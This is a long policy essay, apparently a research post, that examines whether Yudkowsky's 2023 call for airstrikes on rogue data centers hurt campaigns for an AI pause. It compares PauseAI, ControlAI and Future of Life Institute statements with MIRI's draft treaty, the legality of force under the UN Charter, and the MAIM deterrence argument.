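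The second reviewer compared the book with something the TIME article never proposed, so the misreading had lasted two and a half years. The comparison also left Yudkowsky and his co-author open to criticism whatever they wrote, because a reviewer could report a mention of force as shocking or accuse them of hiding it if they seemed to leave it out. This is the best evidence for the fourth step, but it concerns only those two. There is much less evidence that other advocates of a halt have had to answer for the line in reviews or interviews.

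Neither review objects mainly to force. The first reviewer complains that the book ignores climate change and rests on a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss should decide what people do. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book extreme on grounds other than airstrikes. Its subtitle describes the book as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", and the review criticizes the prediction of extinction as an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence.

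### Harm to the author, the halt and milder proposals

Critics who say the line "discredited the movement" may mean that it hurt Yudkowsky, the idea of a halt, or people asking for much less. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Yudkowsky certainly lost the respect of some readers, but he kept an audience. Within days of the article he was on Lex Fridman's podcast, one of the most popular interview shows about technology. Later in 2023, TIME profiled him in its list of the most influential people in AI, though the magazine was not a neutral judge because it had published the article. In 2025 he had a major publisher. None of this shows that people trusted him, since he could have become well known as someone who wants to bomb data centers.

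The airstrike line is more likely to have damaged the halt proposal. Anyone who first heard of a halt from Vice would have taken it to mean a war between great powers, and may not have known that other people wanted to stop AI by other means. This harmed the proposal by adding a second frightening idea to one that was already hard to accept. The extent of the harm is hard to judge, because Reason could reject the halt as extreme for what it would do to the industry.

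The clearest evidence that the airstrike line hurt milder proposals is Andreessen's essay. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of it, objected that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen had presented Yudkowsky's extreme position as that of AI's critics in general. Jacobs was right, since the same passage links to a report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Hinton had not called for bombing. Two months before Andreessen, a leading investor, lumped the critics together, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum had predicted that this would become less likely as more people spoke up, because one man's loss of credibility needn't spread to Hinton, Elon Musk and the rest.

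Other hostile writers separated the talk of airstrikes from modest regulation. After attacking Yudkowsky, Vice said that AI posed lesser risks, such as scams and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, which "can and must be addressed rationally". Solana wanted "a lot more transparency" from AI companies. He ridiculed the six-month pause letter, but chiefly because it had attracted fake signatures, including those of Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule, an embarrassment that predated Yudkowsky's article. Neither writer suggested that the talk of airstrikes had made them more or less supportive of modest regulation. Of the three, only Andreessen, who already opposed modest regulation, treated airstrikes as everybody's position.

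## Campaigns that ask for a pause and leave force out

One reader of the TIME article first thought Yudkowsky should have asked governments to make large training runs illegal and left out how they would enforce the ban. The reader then had doubts, because politicians often talk openly about the prison sentences behind the laws they propose. The best-known organizations that campaign for a pause do what the reader first suggested. They describe the danger, ask for a pause, a treaty or a prohibition, and say little or nothing about what should happen to a country that defies it. On this view, advocates should convince people that governments should act and let governments settle the enforcement later, because mentioning bombing early loses supporters and gains nothing.

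### What PauseAI says about violators

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 and took its name from the pause letter. The group asks in its *FAQ* for "an international pause, enforced by a treaty". It expects China to want one too, provided other countries are certain to stop and there are "sufficient enforcement mechanisms in place", but it does not say what would be sufficient.

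The October 2024 version of the group's policy proposal (PauseAI, 2024) asks for an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would have to approve any large training run. To catch secret runs, governments could track GPUs, reward whistleblowers, monitor energy use, and inspect data centers and chip factories. These measures would help governments discover a breach, but PauseAI lists nothing for them to do afterwards. It also avoids the hardest case, countries that don't sign, by writing that every member of the United Nations must sign.

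In 2026, PauseAI's leaders da Rui and Fournes went a little further in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They call for "a treaty with teeth", a phrase that defenders of the TIME article had also used. By teeth they mean verification and "a standing body to enforce it". They expect holding out to become harder as more countries adopt rules, and they want enough support among major powers to make defection unattractive. That is at least the start of an answer to cheating, but they don't say what the pressure on holdouts would consist of or what would happen if it failed. They explain that they "don't typically write policy" and leave that to organizations such as MIRI and ControlAI.

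PauseAI UK likewise defers to MIRI on treaty texts and the details of enforcement. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for force, so anyone who follows the referral will find the subject PauseAI leaves out.

PauseAI UK has one enforcement idea of its own, an odd one. Once researchers know how to make superhuman AI safe, the international agency would control any such system before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. The idea would not help against a country that cheats before then.

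The British group's best-known success is an open letter of August 2025, which 63 UK politicians signed. The letter criticized the AI lab Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. It shows that politicians will work with a group that has "pause" in its name, but the 63 who signed don't necessarily all want a pause.

PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, which publicly disowned it in 2026 in a dispute about personal attacks on people who work in AI, but the two groups treat enforcement similarly. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an attendee from MIRI, describes how PauseAI US prepared volunteers to visit congressional offices in Washington. The volunteers were to say that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that enemies managed to cooperate during the Cold War, that governments can verify a treaty because the chip supply chain has bottlenecks, and that a ban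 has wide support. The attendee records no talking point about a country that cheats.

PauseAI US leaves out force but still doesn't see itself as moderate. It tells donors that most of its benefit will probably come from moving the Overton window and making milder safety measures possible. This is the window-widening argument again, with a treaty instead of an airstrike as the extreme demand.

### The split with Stop AI

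Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over the idea of civil resistance. PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

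The quarrel was about what activists may do themselves, whereas the airstrike line is about what states may do. Someone can accept lawbreaking by activists and still oppose force by states, though people can easily place lobbying, blocked doors and bombing on a single scale. Stop AI, the group most willing to break the law in protest, has criticized Yudkowsky on social media. One of its most prominent supporters, the writer Émile Torres, objects to talk of state force. Torres warned in 2025 that people in AI safety might start talking about "military strikes", and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky defends state force but condemns private violence.

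### The mass statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, two months after the TIME article, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, an unofficial wiki page, counts more than 350 researchers among them. Sam Altman signed, as did people from Google and Microsoft. Signing was easy for them because the statement proposed no policy and didn't ask them to pause their own work.

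The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote a paper forecasting that great powers would attack each other's AI data centers, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The 2023 sentence therefore probably omits force because of what that single sentence was meant to do, not because of a belief that advocates should never discuss force.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement asks for much more than the six-month pause sought in its 2023 letter. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The new demand has no end date and is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted, though it covers only superintelligence.

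The 2025 statement contains even less about enforcement than the 2023 letter, which said that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not arrange one. The 2025 statement doesn't mention governments, a treaty or countries that refuse to comply.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gathered more than 50,000 signatures soon after publication, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* put the total at 100,000 in November 2025, but the statement's own page showed only 71,390 in July 2026. The institute's count for its 2023 letter also fell after the first days, so early totals for its letters deserve some caution.

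A broad coalition can address enforcement. More than 200 prominent figures, including former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organizers themselves ask "Who would enforce these red lines?" and answer that no single authority exists for AI and that enforcement would probably combine several levels of governance, including a binding treaty. The answer is vague and doesn't mention military force, but Nobel laureates still signed the call.

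### ControlAI's briefings and its plan

The staff of ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, brief legislators one at a time about the risk of extinction. They then ask each one to publicly support binding regulation, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* explains. ControlAI does not organize demonstrations.

The number of lawmakers briefed has grown quickly. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. By March 2026, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. By May 5, 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

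ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but its supporters have agreed to something milder. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes them as recognizing the risk of extinction and supporting binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A member of Parliament can hold both views and still oppose a worldwide halt.

ControlAI writes in the same plan that countries "must ultimately agree to enforce international rules". Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* adds that negotiating and enforcing a prohibition is not the work of a single nonprofit and needs "the weight of nations". So ControlAI says who would enforce the rules but not how. This omission fits poorly with the group's statement in *Designing the DIP* that an effective plan "addresses the entire problem".

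Still, ControlAI is blunt about the danger. Miotti says its staff tell lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words". The group is the clearest example of advocates speaking plainly about extinction without mentioning weapons, an approach that Soares's advice on courage also allows.

### Why these groups avoid the subject

One reason the groups give for leaving force out is that enforcement is other people's work. ControlAI assigns it to governments, and PauseAI leaves the drafting to policy organizations. This division of labor is reasonable, since few people would expect protesters to draft inspection rules.

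The campaigns cite their wish for a broad coalition only as a reason to keep the message simple. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and language that works across the political mainstream. The Future of Life Institute says its "succinct statement" is meant to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Neither mentions force in this connection, but one can infer that they probably left it out to avoid losing supporters. Prince Harry and the religious leaders who signed the institute's statement in 2025 might well have hesitated over a clause about bombing.

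The groups also state nonviolence as a principle, but again they don't apply it to states. da Rui and Fournes warn that the damage would be "catastrophic" if violent factions attached themselves to PauseAI and it did not act fast. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says the group rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would fail. A person can oppose firebombing by activists and still accept the use of military force by a state. But PauseAI counts property damage as violence, so it would have trouble campaigning for anyone, including a state, to destroy a data center.

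The Center for AI Safety acted quickly on such worries. It hired John Sherman, a podcast host, to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

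Funding may also discourage groups from mentioning force. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk, had refused to fund advocacy or anything resembling "calls for violence". The commenter said the fund's definition was broad enough to cover jokes in which a fictional character recommends violence. If this one person's account is accurate, a group that depends on such grants has a strong reason not to write about airstrikes. Legal limits on how much American charities may lobby explain much less, because asking for a treaty counts toward the limit whether or not the charity mentions force.

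The reaction to the TIME article may be another reason. In a later forum discussion, one participant guessed that people had seen others mock Yudkowsky for mentioning military escalation and assumed they would be mocked too. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute don't say this in their published plans and statements, but they would have little reason to advertise it if it were true.

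### Whether a treaty can leave out cheating

A critic can object that a treaty with no stated answer to cheating isn't serious. The objection doesn't apply to the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed nothing that anyone could cheat on. It is stronger against PauseAI, whose argument that China would sign depends on a guarantee that everyone else will stop, and someone has to make that guarantee believable.

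PauseAI could point to the supply chain. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so treaty members could cut off a cheater's supply without using force. This would work best against a country that has few chips. It would also work less well over time. In its own proposal, PauseAI expects that potentially superintelligent models will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less to train, perhaps on ordinary consumer hardware.

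The comparison with the IAEA gives PauseAI a better defense. IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself contains no threat to bomb anyone, but diplomats still take it seriously. Campaigners for a pause could honestly say that they want a similar arrangement for AI.

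North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its bombs through years of sanctions. Other countries have survived North Korea's having the bomb, but if Yudkowsky is right, they would not survive one superintelligence. Leaving out force therefore matters much less for advocates who only want a pause to buy time for safety research.

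Proposing economic penalties instead only postpones the question of force, because a senator can always ask what happens if sanctions fail. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes escalating responses, from export controls to complete economic isolation, but still treats a right of preemptive self-defense as necessary for extreme cases.

Some listeners also conclude on their own that a pause would require force. One forum commenter refused to sign any of the pause letters because they opposed the violent enforcement that an effective treaty would need, and thought a treaty without it would bind only the most ethical developers. Avoiding the subject of force would not have won this person's support.

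### What the silent campaigns have achieved

No government has agreed to a pause, so the campaigns that leave force out have not yet reached their goal, but they have won access and public support. ControlAI acknowledges the long odds in the title of a post about its plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023 and has organized groups in more than 15 countries. About 300 people joined a march it helped organize in London in February 2026.

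Advocates who meet with hesitant officials report obstacles other than the talk of airstrikes. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Connor Leahy, who works with ControlAI, told volunteers in Washington about a congressional staffer who had asked whether they were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a pause by one country would be dumb and that the answer was to negotiate, which apparently made the staffer stop and think. If the airstrike line were a common reason for turning campaigners away, it would probably come up in accounts like these, though advocates choose which stories to tell and officials may be too polite to mention Yudkowsky.

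ControlAI's supporters are better evidence that the harm was limited. Within about three years of the TIME article, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had signed a warning about extinction. The line about airstrikes clearly had not stopped British politicians from addressing the subject. It could still have discouraged some from signing, and it may have done more damage in Washington or to the idea of a halt, which most of these parliamentarians have not endorsed.

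Whether avoiding talk of force helped is harder to judge. The ideal comparison would be a group just like ControlAI that talked about airstrikes in its briefings, but none exists. MIRI comes closest, since its draft treaty includes the use of force and Yudkowsky co-founded it. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at the same series of Canadian parliamentary hearings as ControlAI's staff. At PauseAI US's lobbying days, an organizer was delighted to take a MIRI employee along to a congressional office. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices. Being known for talk of force has not kept MIRI from getting access to politicians, though its staff may well not raise the subject in such meetings.

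The article also drew at least one person into the campaign. Sherman says he knew nothing about AI until he came across the article. But the passage Transformer quotes in his story is the prediction that everyone will die, so he might have reacted the same way without the airstrike line.

If the forum participant was right that other advocates fell silent because they had seen Yudkowsky mocked, the line made people who want a treaty less willing to discuss how to enforce one, an effect that supporter counts can't measure. In February 2025, nearly two years after the article, *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, by a legal scholar in Opinio Juris, called the conversation about enforcement "vital, but only just emerging". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the article had opened up the subject, at least among international lawyers.

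## Treaty proposals that keep force as a last resort

Nine months after the Opinio Juris article, MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would allow a member state to bomb a data center. But the provision comes in the twelfth of fifteen articles, after long rules on training limits, chip tracking, inspections and disputes, and the drafters call force a last resort. Their position is somewhere between that of the TIME article and that of the pause campaigns, which leave the question of force to others.

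### How MIRI came to write a treaty

For most of its history MIRI did technical research on how to make superhuman AI safe. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky had first tried to build such an AI himself, and changed course when he realized how hard it would be to control. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time.

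*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's new Technical Governance Team, is built around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team favors the one in which governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and later use it for a coordinated halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and four members of the governance team published the draft agreement in November. Shortly before the book came out, one of the drafters gave a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and called the book a core motivation for the work. The two texts rest on the same argument, but the book is for general readers and the draft is for treaty negotiators, and they discuss force quite differently.

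### What a violator would face

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of the limit proposed in the 2023 pause letter. Anyone whose hardware had more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Yudkowsky's article contained no numerical limits.

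Members would look for cheating with satellites and other intelligence, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the Council approved, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, but each country's intelligence agencies would also be watching the other. Members would be encouraged, but not required, to monitor non-signatories too.

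A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The Council could also ask a non-signatory for information, but the deadlines and the right to have a dispute heard would apply only to members.

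A country that didn't sign would still face economic pressure from the first day, because members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. It could rent computing power in the members' monitored data centers, and the drafters hope that legal access to chips will persuade countries to join. If members had credible evidence that such a country was working toward superintelligence, they would move on to trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

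The next step is what Article XII calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and destroying facilities. A state that takes one must keep harm to civilians as low as practical, publicly explain what it is attacking and why, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action and can penalize a state that misused the power.

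These limits are real, but the article is more permissive than its "last resort" language suggests. Any member may act alone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own strike. States may skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government could call almost anything involving AI time-sensitive. The evidence need only show that a country "imminently intends" to do the forbidden work.

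The definitions lower the bar further by stating that unauthorized training above the ceiling "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation, so a country that repeated that training run would legally count as trying to build superintelligence. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to argue for a copy of an old model.

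A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still use force against it later. The drafters had North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in mind.

### The words for force

The TIME article uses the phrase "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of the draft agreement instead refers to "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" and never mentions airstrikes. In their notes to Article XII, however, the drafters write that "narrowly targeted airstrikes" should always be a "last resort option", after all other diplomacy has failed.

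The abstract doesn't mention force. In the main text, countries could "escalate to other means at their disposal", and a diagram includes the phrase "Disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The short summary at the top of MIRI's announcement covers only the limits on training and research. A congressional aide could read all of this without learning that the treaty allows bombing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months later for readers who don't want fifty pages, explicitly lists "targeted cyber or military action" among the possible responses, to be used "in extremis".

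David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty, describes it in blunter terms than those in its text. He says a key way to understand it is as "a defensive military coalition", and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

The drafters concede that they could have left force implicit, as similar agreements often do, but they give two reasons for mentioning it. The first is deterrence, which is also one of Yudkowsky's reasons for speaking plainly. The second is that a treaty that openly allows force can also restrict it. The second reason is a good one, since a ban on annexation or regime change would look very odd in a treaty that never allowed an attack.

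The book is closer to the TIME article. Reason quotes its authors as wanting a coalition to destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. Airstrikes now come last in the list, and the word "conventional" guards against the misreading that Yudkowsky had spent two years correcting.

On the book's website, the authors answer the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* with "Not if they understand the threat." They expect even North Korea to want to live. They add only later that if a country goes ahead anyway, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They say this "is not ideal", that governments should make the threat clear beforehand to avoid miscalculation, and that saving humanity could justify limited strikes "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". Russia, the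 violator in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, is now one of six powers in the coalition they imagine.

### What changed besides the wording

The biggest change from Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal is the steps required before a strike. His proposal went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike. Under the draft, a government that wanted to bomb a data center would normally have to try sanctions and the Security Council first, and would then have to justify itself to the public and to the treaty's Council. A country outside the treaty would also know in advance roughly how much computing would prompt action against it.

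The possible targets have hardly changed, since members could still bomb a country that never signed, even before it had built anything dangerous. Article XII makes no exception for nuclear powers. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so there is still a risk of nuclear retaliation, which the drafters don't discuss in that article. In a footnote, they call a non-signatory's superintelligence "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", which is only slightly milder than Yudkowsky's 2023 view that superintelligence is the worse of the two.

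Article XII of the draft goes further than Yudkowsky did, because it would let a single member decide to strike, whereas he had pictured allies acting together.

### Whether a treaty can authorize force against outsiders

Yudkowsky admitted that most treaties bind only their signatories. Forum critics used this as an objection, and much of the argument was about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

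One participant in a forum discussion offered the NPT as a precedent. It lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons but bars other parties from acquiring them. An AI treaty could work similarly, with the permanent members of the Security Council settling matters among themselves through diplomacy and being much less patient with other countries. The great powers might accept airstrikes on those terms, because they would not be the targets. MIRI's draft partly follows this pattern, since it reserves certain powers for the United States and China.

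Another participant replied that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, built nuclear weapons, and did not suffer military action for it. Bombing countries for staying out of a treaty would therefore be new, and contrary to international law. The agreement's drafters cite the same three countries to argue that their treaty has to be stricter than the NPT. They think the world could live with a few extra nuclear powers, but that one superintelligence would be too many. Their argument explains why they want the power to use force, but doesn't make it lawful.

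A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, thought Israel had been right to carry out an attack, apparently the Osirak raid, which Yudkowsky had cited. But the commenter called Yudkowsky's plan an "unprecedented sanctioning of force". Countries had sometimes used force against proliferation, the commenter wrote, but nobody had signed a treaty to "bomb anyone we think has a reactor".

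The Osirak precedent is worse for Yudkowsky than the commenter suggested. Iraq had signed the NPT and accepted inspections at Osirak, and Israel had not signed, so the raid was the reverse of the attack he proposed. Within two weeks the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Osirak shows that a state can bomb a facility it fears and go unpunished, but lawyers would cite it against his proposal.

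The drafters' own examples have a similar weakness. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. The book's website also cites the 2025 American strike as a precedent for such enforcement. But Iraq and Iran both belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their attackers accused them of breaking commitments they had made, whereas a country that never joined an AI treaty would have made no such commitments. The Security Council also had not authorized the 2025 strikes.

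The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. The draft treaty's Article XII relies on self-defense, a right that Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen. A training run is not an attack of either kind, even if it may end in catastrophe. The drafters argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act early. Governments might come to accept that, but it would be a large extension of the law. Treaty members can agree among themselves not to call such strikes aggression, but they cannot remove the rights of a country that hasn't joined.

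The participant who had proposed the NPT model also gave a better answer, which was that force would be lawful if the great powers backed the treaty and the Security Council supervised how force was used. A state that attacked another's data centers on its own, in humanity's name, would have a much weaker case. This argument is legally sound, because the Security Council can act against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member, whatever treaties that member has signed. These powers allowed it to impose sanctions on North Korea after the country left the NPT, though it did not authorize force.

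MIRI's draft treaty treats an appeal to the Security Council as something to try before force, not as permission that a state must obtain. Requiring permission would largely meet the legal objection, but it would leave no lawful way to use force against a permanent member that refused to join, because that member could veto the strike. The Council could approve a strike on a small country that all five permanent members wanted to stop, but Russia would veto a strike on Russia.

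The commenter also worried that a treaty spelling out a right to bomb countries that hadn't signed it might be "very incendiary" as diplomacy, even if it were legal and won a favorable vote at the UN.

### How reviewers and officials responded

Most of the available reactions are to the book, not the draft. Transformer's reviewer agreed that humanity must at some point stop building more powerful AI, but complained that the authors had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible". The reviewer wanted them to point out that all international agreements are implicitly backed by military force, "rather than just talk about bombing datacenters". Because the reviewer shared the authors' worry, the complaint is better evidence that talk of bombing hurts the campaign than an opponent's mockery would be.

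Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more comfortable with the passage. In his *Book Review*, he wrote that states would enforce the ban "at the barrel of a gun, if necessary", and predicted more quips about nuking data centers. He did not endorse a ban but wanted governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce one. He also described the proposal as a treaty "enforced the way any other treaty would be enforced", though the NPT's history shows that this is not true of countries that never joined.

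Reason's reviewer disputed the prediction of extinction, called the whole program "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and thought that militarized international bodies would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". Supporters of blunt talk could still quote the reviewer's concession that, although few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals, "his rhetoric has shaped the debate". The reviewer meant this as a complaint about the talk of extinction, which the reviewer believes makes people readier to hand power over AI to governments and big companies.

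In its review of the book, the New Zealand magazine The Listener brought up the case for airstrikes from Yudkowsky's 2023 article, but attributed it to a recent New York Times op-ed. Careful wording in a new text does little for readers who encounter the old argument in the same review.

Lawfare, which covers national security law, judged the thesis of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies unproven because of three open questions, none of them about enforcement: how hard it is to make AI share human goals, whether a hostile AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House, endorsed the book and urged governments to take "collective and effective action". Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also recommended it. The mention of airstrikes evidently didn't stop either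 man from endorsing the book, but neither endorsed the airstrikes, and the book came out before the treaty text.

Press coverage of the proposed use of force was probably somewhat milder in 2025 than in 2023. Even Reason correctly reported the word "conventional", whereas Vice had misreported the 2023 airstrike proposal as a nuclear threat. But little of this change was due to the treaty wording, because the book still named airstrikes and accepted a risk of nuclear war. Reviewers also had a whole book to discuss, and the idea of bombing a data center was no longer new.

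The wording changed most in the draft agreement, which is much harder to find in the general press. The draft appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, whose audience was likely to be sympathetic. Its notes to Article XII still contain the word "airstrikes", which a hostile columnist could find.

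## Policymakers and security analysts since 2023

Eight months before MIRI published its draft treaty, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who were much better connected in Washington than MIRI, also wrote about attacks on data centers. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In August 2026, a former White House official urged the American government to study how it might stop China from building AI as capable as people, by force if necessary.

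In March 2023, people in the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction. Some security analysts now treat strikes on data centers as an option worth examining. This change does not show that the airstrike line contributed to it, or that it helps people who want a pause or a halt.

### A theory of deterrence that includes strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. They have reason to do so whether they expect the rival to control it, and so be able to dominate everyone else, or to lose control of it and endanger everyone. They also have the means, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers.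 No state makes an open bid for dominance, because it expects the others to wreck the attempt.

A worried state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and could go on to open cyberattacks. It would consider "kinetic" attacks, the military term for physical destruction, only after those steps, and according to the paper they will probably be unnecessary. The paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to feel safe.

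Yudkowsky would agree with some of this. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in the paper that treaties to stop AI development will fail "without the threat of force", and that states should make their threats clear early so that nobody has to carry them out. But they describe strikes as something governments may resort to, and in a list of questions and answers they deny advocating attacks. Hendrycks announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in a post called *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. The commenter who selected the post for wider attention complained that the paper kept calling things inevitable that its authors also thought were good ideas. The complaint is reasonable, but the wording allowed Hendrycks and his co-authors to say they were forecasting strikes. Yudkowsky never had that defense, because his phrase "be willing to destroy" can't be read as a forecast.

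### Why the paper had a politer reception

Readers mostly argued with the paper as they would with any defense proposal. Delaney, a researcher at a policy institute, restated it as three claims leading to two conclusions and examined the grounds for each. On LessWrong, commenters objected that a state could put its computers in a bunker, that outsiders could not tell how close a project was to becoming dangerous, and that a cyberattack would disable a data center for a few weeks at most. One commenter thought no rational government would risk war over a mere possibility. These are serious objections, unlike Mike Solana's comment to Yudkowsky that he sounded like a raving lunatic.

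The commenter who had complained about inevitability also praised the paper's "surprising candor", especially its open inclusion of conventional missile strikes. That started an argument about why other people in AI policy avoided the subject. davekasten, who said he was perhaps too deep in Washington policy to understand the problem, wrote that American officials had long since declared physical force an acceptable response to some cyberattacks. He said the gaffe in Washington would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it.

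The reply came from the participant, mentioned earlier, who blamed other advocates' silence on the mockery of Yudkowsky. Some people had tried to convince this participant that Yudkowsky's mention of military escalation was "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy". This is the strongest first-hand report that insiders believed the line had done damage. But when pressed for evidence, they pointed to Twitter threads and conversations in which opponents made fun of him. The participant doesn't mention a canceled meeting or a lost vote, which would have been better evidence.

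A third person in the thread blamed the way Yudkowsky had written the article. This person argued that it had no escalation ladder and didn't explain how to reach an agreement or detect cheating, so an official reading it would see no sign that Yudkowsky understood how much he was asking for. The criticism is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky did propose tracking chips, though he didn't say how. The same person thought that officials need concrete evidence or expert opinion, because few of them have the time or inclination to judge an abstract argument that AI will kill everyone.

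This person had also worried in 2023 that the article would look bad for "safety as a whole", but no longer thought so by 2025. Concern about AI had spread to enough different people, many with good reputations of their own, that PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks could each say they were not like the others. If that is right, any harm the line did to other advocates was probably worst in the first year or so, when there were fewer advocates a politician might have heard of.

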